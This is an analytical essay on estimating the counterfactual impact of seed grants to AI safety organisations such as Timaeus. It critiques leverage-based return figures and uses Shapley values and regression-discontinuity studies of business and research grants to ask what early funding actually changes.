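Manifund's method measures how much money an organisation attracts, not how much good it does. Resolution had only just begun to spend its grant when Manifund made the calculation. Resolution says in its launch announcement that it hopes to raise at least ten times its initial target if its early work goes well. If it raises that much, the calculated return on the 2023 grant will be roughly ten times higher.

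The method also penalises organisations that need little money. If two groups solve the same problem, one for $5 million and the other for $160 million, the first has a much lower return. Kocherga, the Moscow community centre that stopped needing grants, would have no return. Coefficient Giving describes its spending figures as a proxy and says its "ultimate goal isn't to move money".

The money that comes later is a cost, because its donor could have spent it on something else. GiveWell's *Revisiting leverage* (2018) explains how the charity evaluator accounts for this, using an imaginary charity that buys $5,000 worth of magic pills. The government then spends $5,000 to distribute them, and the pills save 1,000 lives. Without the charity, the government would have spent its $5,000 on something that saved 250 lives.

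In one example, a charity and a government each spend $5,000 on a programme that saves 1,000 lives, and the government's money would otherwise have saved 250 lives. GiveWell at first counted both sums as costs, which gives $10 for each life saved. It now counts only the charity's $5,000 but subtracts the 250 lives, which leaves 750 lives saved at about $6.67 each. Manifund's method would treat the government's $5,000 as the charity's return, without accounting for what else that money could have done.

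If Coefficient Giving would otherwise have spent the $32 million on work 80% as valuable, bringing the money to Timaeus's part of Resolution gained only $6.4 million worth of good. The 80% is an example, as it was for MATS.

GiveWell (2011) had already warned against taking charities' claims about how much other money they attract at face value. When it began to estimate this effect for every charity it recommended, the adjustments were fairly small. They ranged from a 20% reduction in a charity's estimated cost-effectiveness to a doubling, compared with counting all costs equally. However, those charities were mostly well established. GiveWell acknowledges that its model leaves out the long-term value of showing that a new idea works so that governments adopt it, which is closer to what a seed funder does. A good seed grant could therefore do much better than double its value, but GiveWell's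 figures don't support a number like 53.

Finally, funders who use the venture capital model assume that their seed money caused what came later. This assumption matters to a donor who wants to do good, because if someone else would have paid, most of the good would have happened anyway. An investor can ignore the question, since they own the shares even if other people would have bought them.

### What the grant changed

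The counterfactual effect of a seed grant depends on four numbers. Let p1 be the chance that the organisation exists with the grant, and p0 the chance that it exists without it. V is the value at stake if it exists, and T is the value of the months gained if the grant only lets it start sooner. The expected effect is

(p1 − p0) × V + p0 × T

Suppose p1 is 0.9 and p0 is 0.8, and the grant never prevents an organisation from forming. The organisation then has an 80% chance of existing with or without the grant, in which case the grant adds only T. It has a 10% chance of existing only because of the grant, which then adds V. In the remaining 10% of cases, it wouldn't exist even with the grant, so the grant adds nothing.

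For Timaeus, we can set V at Manifund's $32 million and T at $0.5 million. With the same probabilities, the effect is 0.1 × $32 million plus 0.8 × $0.5 million, which is $3.6 million, or about 25 times the grant. If p0 is also 0.9, the first term is zero and the effect is $0.45 million, or about three times the grant.

These inputs are illustrative. The table shows results for other values of p0, and for V reduced to $6.4 million to allow for Coefficient Giving's other uses of the money. Throughout, p1 is 0.9 and T is $0.5 million.

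| Chance without the grant (p0) | Return if V is $32 million | Return if V is $6.4 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 201 times | 40 times |
| 0.5 | 91 times | 20 times |
| 0.8 | 25 times | 7 times |
| 0.9 | 3 times | 3 times |

Manifund's figure could also be too low. If Timaeus had only an even chance of existing without the grant, and Coefficient Giving's money had no other good use, the return would be well above 53. Manifund takes credit for only about a quarter of the $32 million, based on its share of the 2023 money, but all $32 million would have depended on a grant that decided whether Timaeus existed.

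p0 was probably fairly high, since two other funders soon approved the team's applications. In a note to Richardson's review, Austin Chen recalls that regrantors hesitated over Timaeus because everyone thought it was obviously good but nobody knew whose budget should pay for it. A project like that is likely to get funded unless all the funders wait too long.

We still can't tell from that whether p0 was 0.8 or 0.9. With V at $32 million, the difference is worth $3.15 million, or 22 times the grant. One case isn't enough to estimate a probability that precisely, so even a careful estimate of the return could easily be wrong by a factor of eight.

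The value of the months gained is also uncertain. Manifund argues that helping a safety project start three months earlier could be very valuable, citing a forecast called AI 2040 in which the leading AI company is only three months ahead when it fully automates AI research. But a project that started three months early in 2023 may lose some or all of that lead before it matters most, while it waits for staff or for better AI models to study. If p0 was 0.9, the months gained would have to be worth about $8.4 million for the grant to have done $7.6 million of good. That is 14 times what Timaeus raised in 2023.

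The regrantors also could not have known that V would be $32 million. If they had given such a result a one in twenty chance, and otherwise expected little, their estimate of V would have been $1.6 million. Raising the chance that Timaeus existed by ten percentage points would then have been worth $160,000, slightly more than the grant cost. The grant could still have been a good decision, but mostly because of what the team might do in its first months.

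### Sharing the credit

When several funders support the same organisation, the sum of their counterfactual effects doesn't always equal their combined effect. Astral Codex Ten lists helping to create Manifold Markets among its programme's achievements, and the LTFF also funded the company's founders. If Manifold needed both funders, each can truthfully say that the company wouldn't exist without them, and adding their claims counts it twice. If either would have been enough, neither made a counterfactual difference, and the sum is zero.

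The Shapley value, a method from cooperative game theory, divides the credit among funders so that their shares add up to the total. Each funder's share is the amount it adds when the funders join one at a time, averaged over every possible order.

If a project needs both a large funder and a seed funder, whichever joins second makes it possible. Each funder is second in one of the two possible orders, so each gets half the credit.

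If either of two seed funders, A and B, would do, there are six orders:

| Order of arrival | Who makes the project possible |
|---|---|
| Large funder, A, B | A |
| Large funder, B, A | B |
| A, large funder, B | Large funder |
| B, large funder, A | Large funder |
| A, B, large funder | Large funder |
| B, A, large funder | Large funder |

The large funder gets 2/3 of the credit and each seed funder gets 1/6. *Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) reaches the same split for an organisation with one job and two equally good candidates. A seed funder's credit falls quickly as the number of alternatives grows. If any one of five seed funders would have been enough, each gets 1/30.

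Sempere argues that funders should try to maximise their Shapley values instead of their counterfactual effects. For example, twenty people might have to choose between separate projects worth 10 each and a joint project worth 100 that needs all of them. Each person's counterfactual effect from joining is 100, so people who maximise counterfactual effects will all join and produce 100 in total. Their Shapley values are only 5 each if they join but 10 each if they work separately, so people who maximise Shapley values will work separately and produce 200. The order in which funders contribute doesn't affect their Shapley values, so a funder can't gain credit by waiting until everyone else has paid.

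But a funder that relies on Shapley values can choose the wrong project when another funder has already decided. Suppose a small fund can support either a project worth 3 that another fund is almost certain to pay for, or a project worth 1 that nobody else will support. Either fund could pay for the first project alone, so the small fund's Shapley value is 1.5 for that project and 1 for the second. If it chooses the first, the second never happens. It would do better to treat the other fund's decision as settled and ask what its own money would change.

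Timaeus illustrates the difference. If either Manifund or SFF could have provided the seed money, but the large funding had to come from Coefficient Giving, Manifund's Shapley value would be a sixth of $32 million, or $5.3 million, which is 37 times its grant. Manifund would get this credit even if SFF had been certain to pay. If Coefficient Giving had another use for its money that was 80% as good, the funders would share only the $6.4 million improvement, and Manifund would get about $1.1 million.

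The answer also depends on who counts as a separate contributor. If Manifund and Coefficient Giving were both necessary, Manifund gets half the credit. But Manifund's grant came from four regrantors. If all four were necessary and we count them separately, each of the five contributors gets a fifth, so the regrantors together get 80% for the same grant. Adding the founders, who were surely necessary, would reduce every funder's share.

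Shapley values are more useful for dividing credit, or for deciding how much to repay early funders, than for choosing the next grant. The main uncertainty remains in either case, because someone still has to judge which funders were necessary.

### When a few successes are enough

Manifund argues that "looking at a few successes can prove the value" of its programme, because giving is hits-based. Open Philanthropy explained this idea in 2016, when it said it was willing to support work that was more than 90% likely to fail. It compared two hypothetical $1 million grants. One is certain to prevent 500 deaths, while the other has a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 and otherwise achieves nothing. Both prevent 500 deaths in expectation, so a funder who wants to do as much good as possible should value them equally. If the possible success were any larger, the risky grant would be better.

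A high failure rate is a poor reason to reject a programme. If one of Manifund's grants did $7.6 million of good that wouldn't have happened otherwise, the programme would have been worth its $5.2 million even if every other grant had achieved nothing. Probably fewer than one in ten seed grants lead to a large organisation, but that share can't show whether a programme was worth its cost unless we also know how much good the successful grants did.

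Some funders outside AI safety have used this reasoning with more careful measurements. Duflo and Kremer (2023) describe Development Innovation Ventures, a fund at the American aid agency USAID that paid for new ways to fight poverty. In its first two years it supported 41 innovations, and nine of them reached more than a million people. The economists could put a money value on the benefits of five, which came to $281 million by 2019, 17 times what the fund had spent on all 41. The Global Innovation Fund's *GIF Social Rate of Return* uses the same method, comparing the benefits of five of its 38 early investments with the cost of the whole portfolio.

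This method needs only a few successes to show that a fund was worth its cost. It compares the benefits of the five successes with the cost of the whole fund and leaves out any good the other projects did. The true return is therefore at least as high as the calculated one, provided that the fund caused those benefits and the other projects did no serious harm. The method also measures benefits to people instead of money raised. Kremer helped to found the USAID fund, so he isn't an independent judge of it. USAID (2022) prints the 17-to-1 figure beside a total of $172 million in awards, but the figure comes from the early portfolio, which cost only about $17 million.

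Manifund's version is weaker because it doesn't measure benefits and hasn't shown that the successes depended on its money. Open Philanthropy seems to have better evidence that the hits it cites depended on their funders. For example, a history of the contraceptive pill credits Katharine McCormick as the only funder of crucial early research. Other people might still have developed the pill, but no second donor was waiting to pay for that work. Open Philanthropy admits that its examples may reflect survivorship bias. It also warns that funders who choose projects on a superficial understanding are likely to duplicate one another's work.

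A few successes can also mislead because the grant with the highest estimated return is often one whose value the funder has overestimated, or one that other funders would have chosen too. Alexander's grants to people with impressive credentials usually did better than his bets on small startups. His example was an animal welfare group that Open Philanthropy already supported, and he wondered whether his money had mattered less there. The group still seemed to need more money, so a grantee's good reputation doesn't prove that other funders would have covered the grant.

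*How many hits does hits-based giving get?* offered $1,500 to anyone who would measure how often such grants succeed. That count would help, but it would also have to identify which successes needed the grant. On the illustrative figures, if p0 was 0.8, Timaeus alone justifies about 70% of what Manifund spent on regranting, and one or two more grants with a similar effect would cover the rest. If p0 was 0.9, Timaeus justifies less than 9%, and the programme would need about twelve grants as good as that one to break even.

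## What studies with a comparison group show about early grants

A single case like Timaeus can't show how likely an organisation would have been to exist without its seed grant. To study this problem for business and research grants, researchers have compared winners with applicants who narrowly missed the money. Most of these studies find that a first grant makes later funding more likely, but also that many winners would have raised more money anyway. Nobody appears to have published such a study of AI safety grants.

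### Comparing narrow winners with narrow losers

Suppose a funder scores applicants out of 100 and funds everyone who gets at least 70. A few years later, 40% of those who scored in the 70s have raised more money, compared with 20% of those who scored in the 60s. Part of this gap exists because the funder chose stronger applicants. If the success rate rises by one percentage point for each extra point of score within each group, the ten-point difference in average score explains ten percentage points of the gap. The other ten appear as a jump at the cutoff of 70, which is the effect of the grant.

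Researchers call this method regression discontinuity. After allowing for the trend on each side, it estimates

effect of the grant = success rate just above the line − success rate just below it

If success means that an organisation exists, the estimated jump is p1 − p0 in the formula for a seed grant's effect. The estimate already accounts for replaceability, because rejected applicants can look for money elsewhere and the jump shrinks if they find it.

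The method works only if similar applicants fall on either side of the cutoff more or less by luck. It fails if an evaluator who knows the cutoff can raise a favourite's score above it. Researchers can check whether the two groups looked alike before the decision, but not whether they differed in ways nobody recorded. If winners also get something besides money, such as advice, the method can't separate its effect from that of the money.

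Even a valid result applies only to applicants near the funding cutoff. Timaeus was probably well above that cutoff, since the regrantors thought it was obviously good. But a funder deciding whether to raise or lower its standard needs to know about borderline applicants specifically.

### Small grants to energy companies

The US government's Small Business Innovation Research programme pays small companies to develop new technology. *Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017) studied the programme's Department of Energy grants and found that a first grant roughly doubles a company's chance of later raising venture capital. An earlier version, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell, 2014), found that the chance rises from 10% to 19%. The grant was worth about $150,000, which is at the top of the usual range for a seed grant in AI safety.

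The U.S. Department of Energy runs many narrow competitions, on subjects such as solar-powered desalination. Officials rank the applicants in each one with help from outside experts, without knowing how many will be funded. A separate office decides that number afterwards. A typical competition has about ten applicants and one or two winners. *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy* (Howell, 2019) covers more than 4,500 companies that applied between 1995 and 2013.

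About 19 of every 100 winners near the funding cutoff raised venture capital, but 10 of those 19 would have done so without the grant. A funder that claimed all 19 as successes would overstate its effect by a factor of two. Each additional company with venture capital took about 11 grants, or $1.7 million.

Howell also tested whether investors responded to the award itself or to the work the money paid for. Among companies with the same award status, those that officials ranked higher did no better, which suggests that officials couldn't recognise the companies investors would want. A sensible investor would therefore have learned little from the award itself. Howell concludes that the money probably helped companies show that their technology worked. For example, Oscilla Power won a grant in May 2011 to test parts of a wave-energy system and raised $1.6 million from investors that November.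 Its chief executive credited the testing and saw no value in the award as an endorsement.

This is some evidence against Jesse Hoogland's view that Manifund's public backing helped Timaeus with SFF. However, an investor can examine a prototype and estimate its sales, while an AI safety funder has less evidence to judge by and may rely more on people it trusts. A regrantor's written reasons are also more informative than a company's name on a list of awards.

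Winners could then apply for a second grant of up to $1 million. Howell weights each company's patents by how often later patents cite them. On this measure, the first grant added about 30 patents and the second about 20, so the first added roughly ten times as many per dollar. The second grant had no statistically significant effect on jobs, revenue or wages. Too few companies applied for the second grant to use the same method, but the simpler comparison probably overstates its benefits.

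The result may be poor partly because the best companies no longer needed the programme. *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, Howell's summary for the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that almost 40% of first-grant winners never applied for a second. A successful AI safety non-profit usually can't raise money from investors, so it has to return to philanthropists. Large second grants could therefore be more useful in AI safety than they were in this programme.

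### Research grants in the Netherlands

Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, studied a Dutch grant of €250,000 for researchers who had recently finished a PhD. The title refers to the tendency for people who have succeeded to succeed again. The study compared the two lowest-ranked winners in each competition with the two highest-ranked losers. Of these winners, 26% later won a mid-career grant, compared with 10% of the losers. After eight years, the winners had raised about €180,000 more than the losers, not counting the first grant.

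The first grant had no measurable effect on research output. Applicants who narrowly won and those who narrowly lost had similar numbers of publications and citations both before and after the grant. Under Manifund's method, the extra €180,000 would still count as a return on the grant. Some of that money might otherwise have gone to other researchers, since grant budgets are limited.

Part of the gap arose because losers stopped applying. Of the narrow winners, 59% applied for a mid-career grant, compared with 40% of the narrow losers. Bol and colleagues call this share of the gap substantial but don't give a figure. Their percentages allow a rough estimate:

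- A quarter of the losers who applied were successful. If losers had applied as often as winners, with the same success rate, about 15% of them would have won a grant instead of 10%. That closes 5 of the 16 points.
- Of the winners who applied, 44% were successful. If winners had applied as rarely as losers, about 18% of them would have won a grant instead of 26%. That closes 8 of the 16 points.

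The difference in applications therefore explains about 30% to 50% of the gap. The true share would be lower if the people who didn't apply were weaker candidates than those who did.

Leaving academia or moving abroad did not explain why the unsuccessful applicants had stopped applying. This supports EA Funds' view that capable people can be discouraged fairly easily, although founders may be more persistent than academics. Bol and colleagues suggest telling unsuccessful applicants how close they came, which would cost a funder almost nothing.

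A much larger replication found a smaller effect. *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*, by the Research on Research Institute (RoRI) and several partners, covers about 110,000 applications to six funders in Europe and North America. Near the funding cutoff, 20% of applicants who won a grant received a later one, compared with 18% of those who didn't. There was about a 9% chance that the true difference was in the opposite direction. RoRI's *Largest study of its kind shows that the 'Matthew effect' in science* says the effect "holds true", but doesn't make clear how much smaller it is than in the Dutch study.

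The replication also suggests that winners did better mainly because they applied more often, since their later applications didn't get higher scores. It follows people only within one funder, so an unsuccessful applicant who found money elsewhere looks the same in the data as one who gave up. The paper is a preprint that has been reviewed but not yet revised.

### Angel investment in new companies

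Angel investors put their own money into young companies. Kerr, Lerner and Schoar (2011), in *The Consequences of Entrepreneurial Finance*, followed 130 companies that approached two American angel groups between 2001 and 2006. The larger group, Tech Coast Angels, recorded how many members were interested in each company. It funded 17% of companies that interested 15 to 19 members, but 38% of those that interested 20 to 24. The study uses this jump in funding as its cutoff, and for the other group it uses a similar jump based on members' scores.

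Companies just above the line were 22 to 25 percentage points more likely to survive at least four years. They were not clearly more likely to raise further money, since the estimated difference was plus 7 points in one version of the analysis and minus 3 in another.

A simple comparison gives a different result, with funded companies 21 to 27 percentage points more likely than unfunded ones to raise money later. Much of that difference may be because the angels chose companies that other investors would have liked anyway. The same could be true of an AI safety funder whose grantees often go on to raise large sums.

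Neither result from the line is precise. The 7-point estimate has a margin of error of about 17 points, so an effect as large as the one Howell found is still possible. The survival result also looks too large for the money alone to explain. Companies above the line were only 32 points more likely to get funding, so the investment would have had to raise a company's chance of survival by about 70 points to produce that result.

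Neither angel group had a fixed rule for what to fund, so Kerr and colleagues had to find the funding cutoff in the data. They use the results mainly to check the direction of the effects. They suggest that the angels' advice and contacts may have helped more than the money. That would fit Robert Long's case, where Joel Becker's encouragement to start a research group may have mattered more than the $7,200.

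The study leaves out companies that withdrew from consideration at Tech Coast Angels. Most of them withdrew because venture capital firms had funded them, so they are the clearest cases in which other investors could replace the angels' money. A study of AI safety grants should include applicants who withdrew because they found other funding, or it will make the grants look more important than they were.

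### Evidence from other business grants

*The Causal Effects of R&D Grants* (Santoleri, Mina and colleagues, 2022) examined a European programme that received 14,904 applications and made 719 grants of roughly €0.5 million to €2.5 million. Winning a grant more than doubled a company's chance of raising private investment. The programme also gave a "Seal of Excellence" to companies that deserved a grant but missed out because the budget was too small. Companies with the seal did no better than others without a grant, which supports Howell's conclusion that the money matters more than the endorsement.

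The same programme gave separate grants of €50,000, which had no detectable effect on companies' performance. Santoleri and colleagues think they were probably too small and paid for work too far from the market. This is a warning for seed funders, but €50,000 is much more useful to one person than to a company, and Joseph Bloom needed about that much for six months of research.

Studies elsewhere have also had mixed results. Santoleri and colleagues cite a study of Chinese innovation grants that found no effect on survival, patents or venture funding, and a study of a regional Italian programme that found no effect on investment. A first grant could therefore plausibly double the chance of later funding, but funders can't assume that it will.

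### What is different about AI safety

In AI safety, the same people often advise several funders, whereas investors in energy companies don't usually decide who gets a government grant. Evan Hubinger, for example, has been both an LTFF manager and a Manifund regrantor. The LTFF also referred two applications, worth $501,000, to other funders between January 2022 and April 2023. If applicants whom a fund narrowly rejects often get money from other funders, a study would find little difference between them and the applicants it funded. That would show that the fund's decisions changed little, but not that the money was useless. Close contact between funders could also make it harder for rejected applicants to get money elsewhere, if other funders hear about a refusal and copy it.

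The small number of grants is a bigger problem. The table shows roughly how many applicants a simple randomised trial would need for an 80% chance of detecting various effects at the usual 5% significance level. Regression discontinuity generally needs more applicants, because it also has to estimate the trend on each side of the cutoff.

| Success rate without the grant | Success rate with it | Similar to | Applicants needed in each group |
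|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26% | Bol and colleagues | about 90 |
| 10% | 19% | Howell | about 240 |
| 4% | 8% | A doubled chance of a large organisation | about 550 |
| 18% | 20% | RoRI's replication | about 6,000 |

The LTFF has made just over 820 grants in total, and most were not close to the funding threshold. A study of its grants could therefore hardly detect even a doubling in the share of applicants who later build large organisations. It would be more likely to detect an effect on a more common outcome, such as whether the applicant still works on AI safety two years later.

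Choosing an outcome to measure is harder for AI safety organisations than for businesses, whose revenue shows that customers value what they do. Later grants show only what other funders think, and in the Netherlands they increased without any measurable improvement in research. In a better study, experts might assess applicants' later work without knowing who had received a grant.

### Asking applicants what they would have done

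A funder can also ask applicants what they would do without a grant. Long said in his application how he would spend his time, and the LTFF's Thomas Larsen predicted what Bloom would do if the fund refused him. But no one seems to have published a survey of a large group of AI safety applicants that compares their answers to this question with what the unsuccessful ones went on to do.

In 2023 the LTFF's managers said they were evaluating their past grants, particularly those that paid people to learn new skills. They hoped to share data within months and were trying to involve outside evaluators to reduce bias. Sempere's earlier review of LTFF grants covered only people who received money. A survey of grantees has the same limitation, and grantees also have a reason to say the money was essential.

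If a funder asked all applicants before its decision whether they would continue without a grant, it could later check the answers of those it rejected. Suppose 50 unsuccessful applicants had said they would drop their project without a grant, but a year later only 25 had. The funder could then assume that about half the grantees who gave the same answer would have continued too. Applicants should give their answers confidentially to someone outside the fund, since they might otherwise exaggerate to improve their chances.

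The survey would need to follow applicants who gave up as well as those who tried again. An earlier study had found that applicants who narrowly missed a research grant and later reapplied went on to do more highly cited work than those who narrowly won one. RoRI's replication found a similar pattern among people who reapplied, but no difference once it included those who didn't. The pattern probably arose because the weaker losers had dropped out, not because failure had improved the rest.

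### Data that could support a study

The average scores that decided LTFF applications look like the best starting point. The fund's 327 grants from January 2022 to April 2023 were about half of the applications that passed initial screening, so it must have rejected about 300 others that passed. If a third of each group scored near the funding cutoff, there would be about 100 applicants on each side. That might be enough to detect an effect as large as the Dutch one, but not the smaller effect in Howell's study.

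The managers knew roughly what score an application needed for funding, so they could have raised a favourite's score to get it funded. An unusually large number of scores just above the threshold would be a sign of this. The LTFF raised the threshold at the end of 2022, so researchers could compare applicants with the same score before and after the change. But FTX had just collapsed, so the later applicants also had fewer other funders to turn to.

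In summer 2023, the LTFF decided to put on hold roughly the lowest-rated 40% of the grants its managers thought were worth funding, which created another possible natural experiment. Some applicants could get their money at once, while others had to wait. Comparing applicants just above and just below the 40% mark could show how much harm a delay does, which we can only guess at for Timaeus.

The sample would be small, though. The LTFF had been making about 20 grants a month, so holding back 40% of three months' grants would affect only about 24 people, and fewer would have scores near the cutoff. Researchers would also need to know whether the managers followed the scores strictly and which applicants were eventually funded. Some applicants did not know about the hold. One wrote that they had applied at the end of April and had heard nothing four months later, despite sending two emails.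 Such an applicant faced uncertainty as well as delay, and might have behaved differently if the fund had given them a date.

SFF's S-process also produces detailed ratings, but it's less suitable for studying first grants. Nearly all applicants in past rounds already had a Speculation Grant, so there is almost no comparison group without early money. An applicant who barely qualifies may also get only a small amount, which leaves little or no difference in funding between applicants just above and just below the cutoff. And because funders settle their budgets last, they can move the cutoff to include a particular organisation.

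It might be more promising to compare organisations that had similar average ratings but received different amounts because a recommender with influence over a lot of money favoured one of them. This would measure the effect of extra funding rather than of a first grant. The grantmaking.ai round is closer to seed funding. More than 500 applications to it were unsuccessful, so if the evaluators kept their scores, researchers should have plenty of rejected applicants to follow.

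Sharing any of these records would require care, because many applicants never agreed to let outsiders see them. Howell had to become an unpaid Energy Department employee to use its confidential rankings. The LTFF's successor, the Transformative AI Fund, could avoid some of these problems by asking applicants for permission at the start. It could also draw lots among borderline applications it considers about equally good, then track what happens to everyone in the draw.
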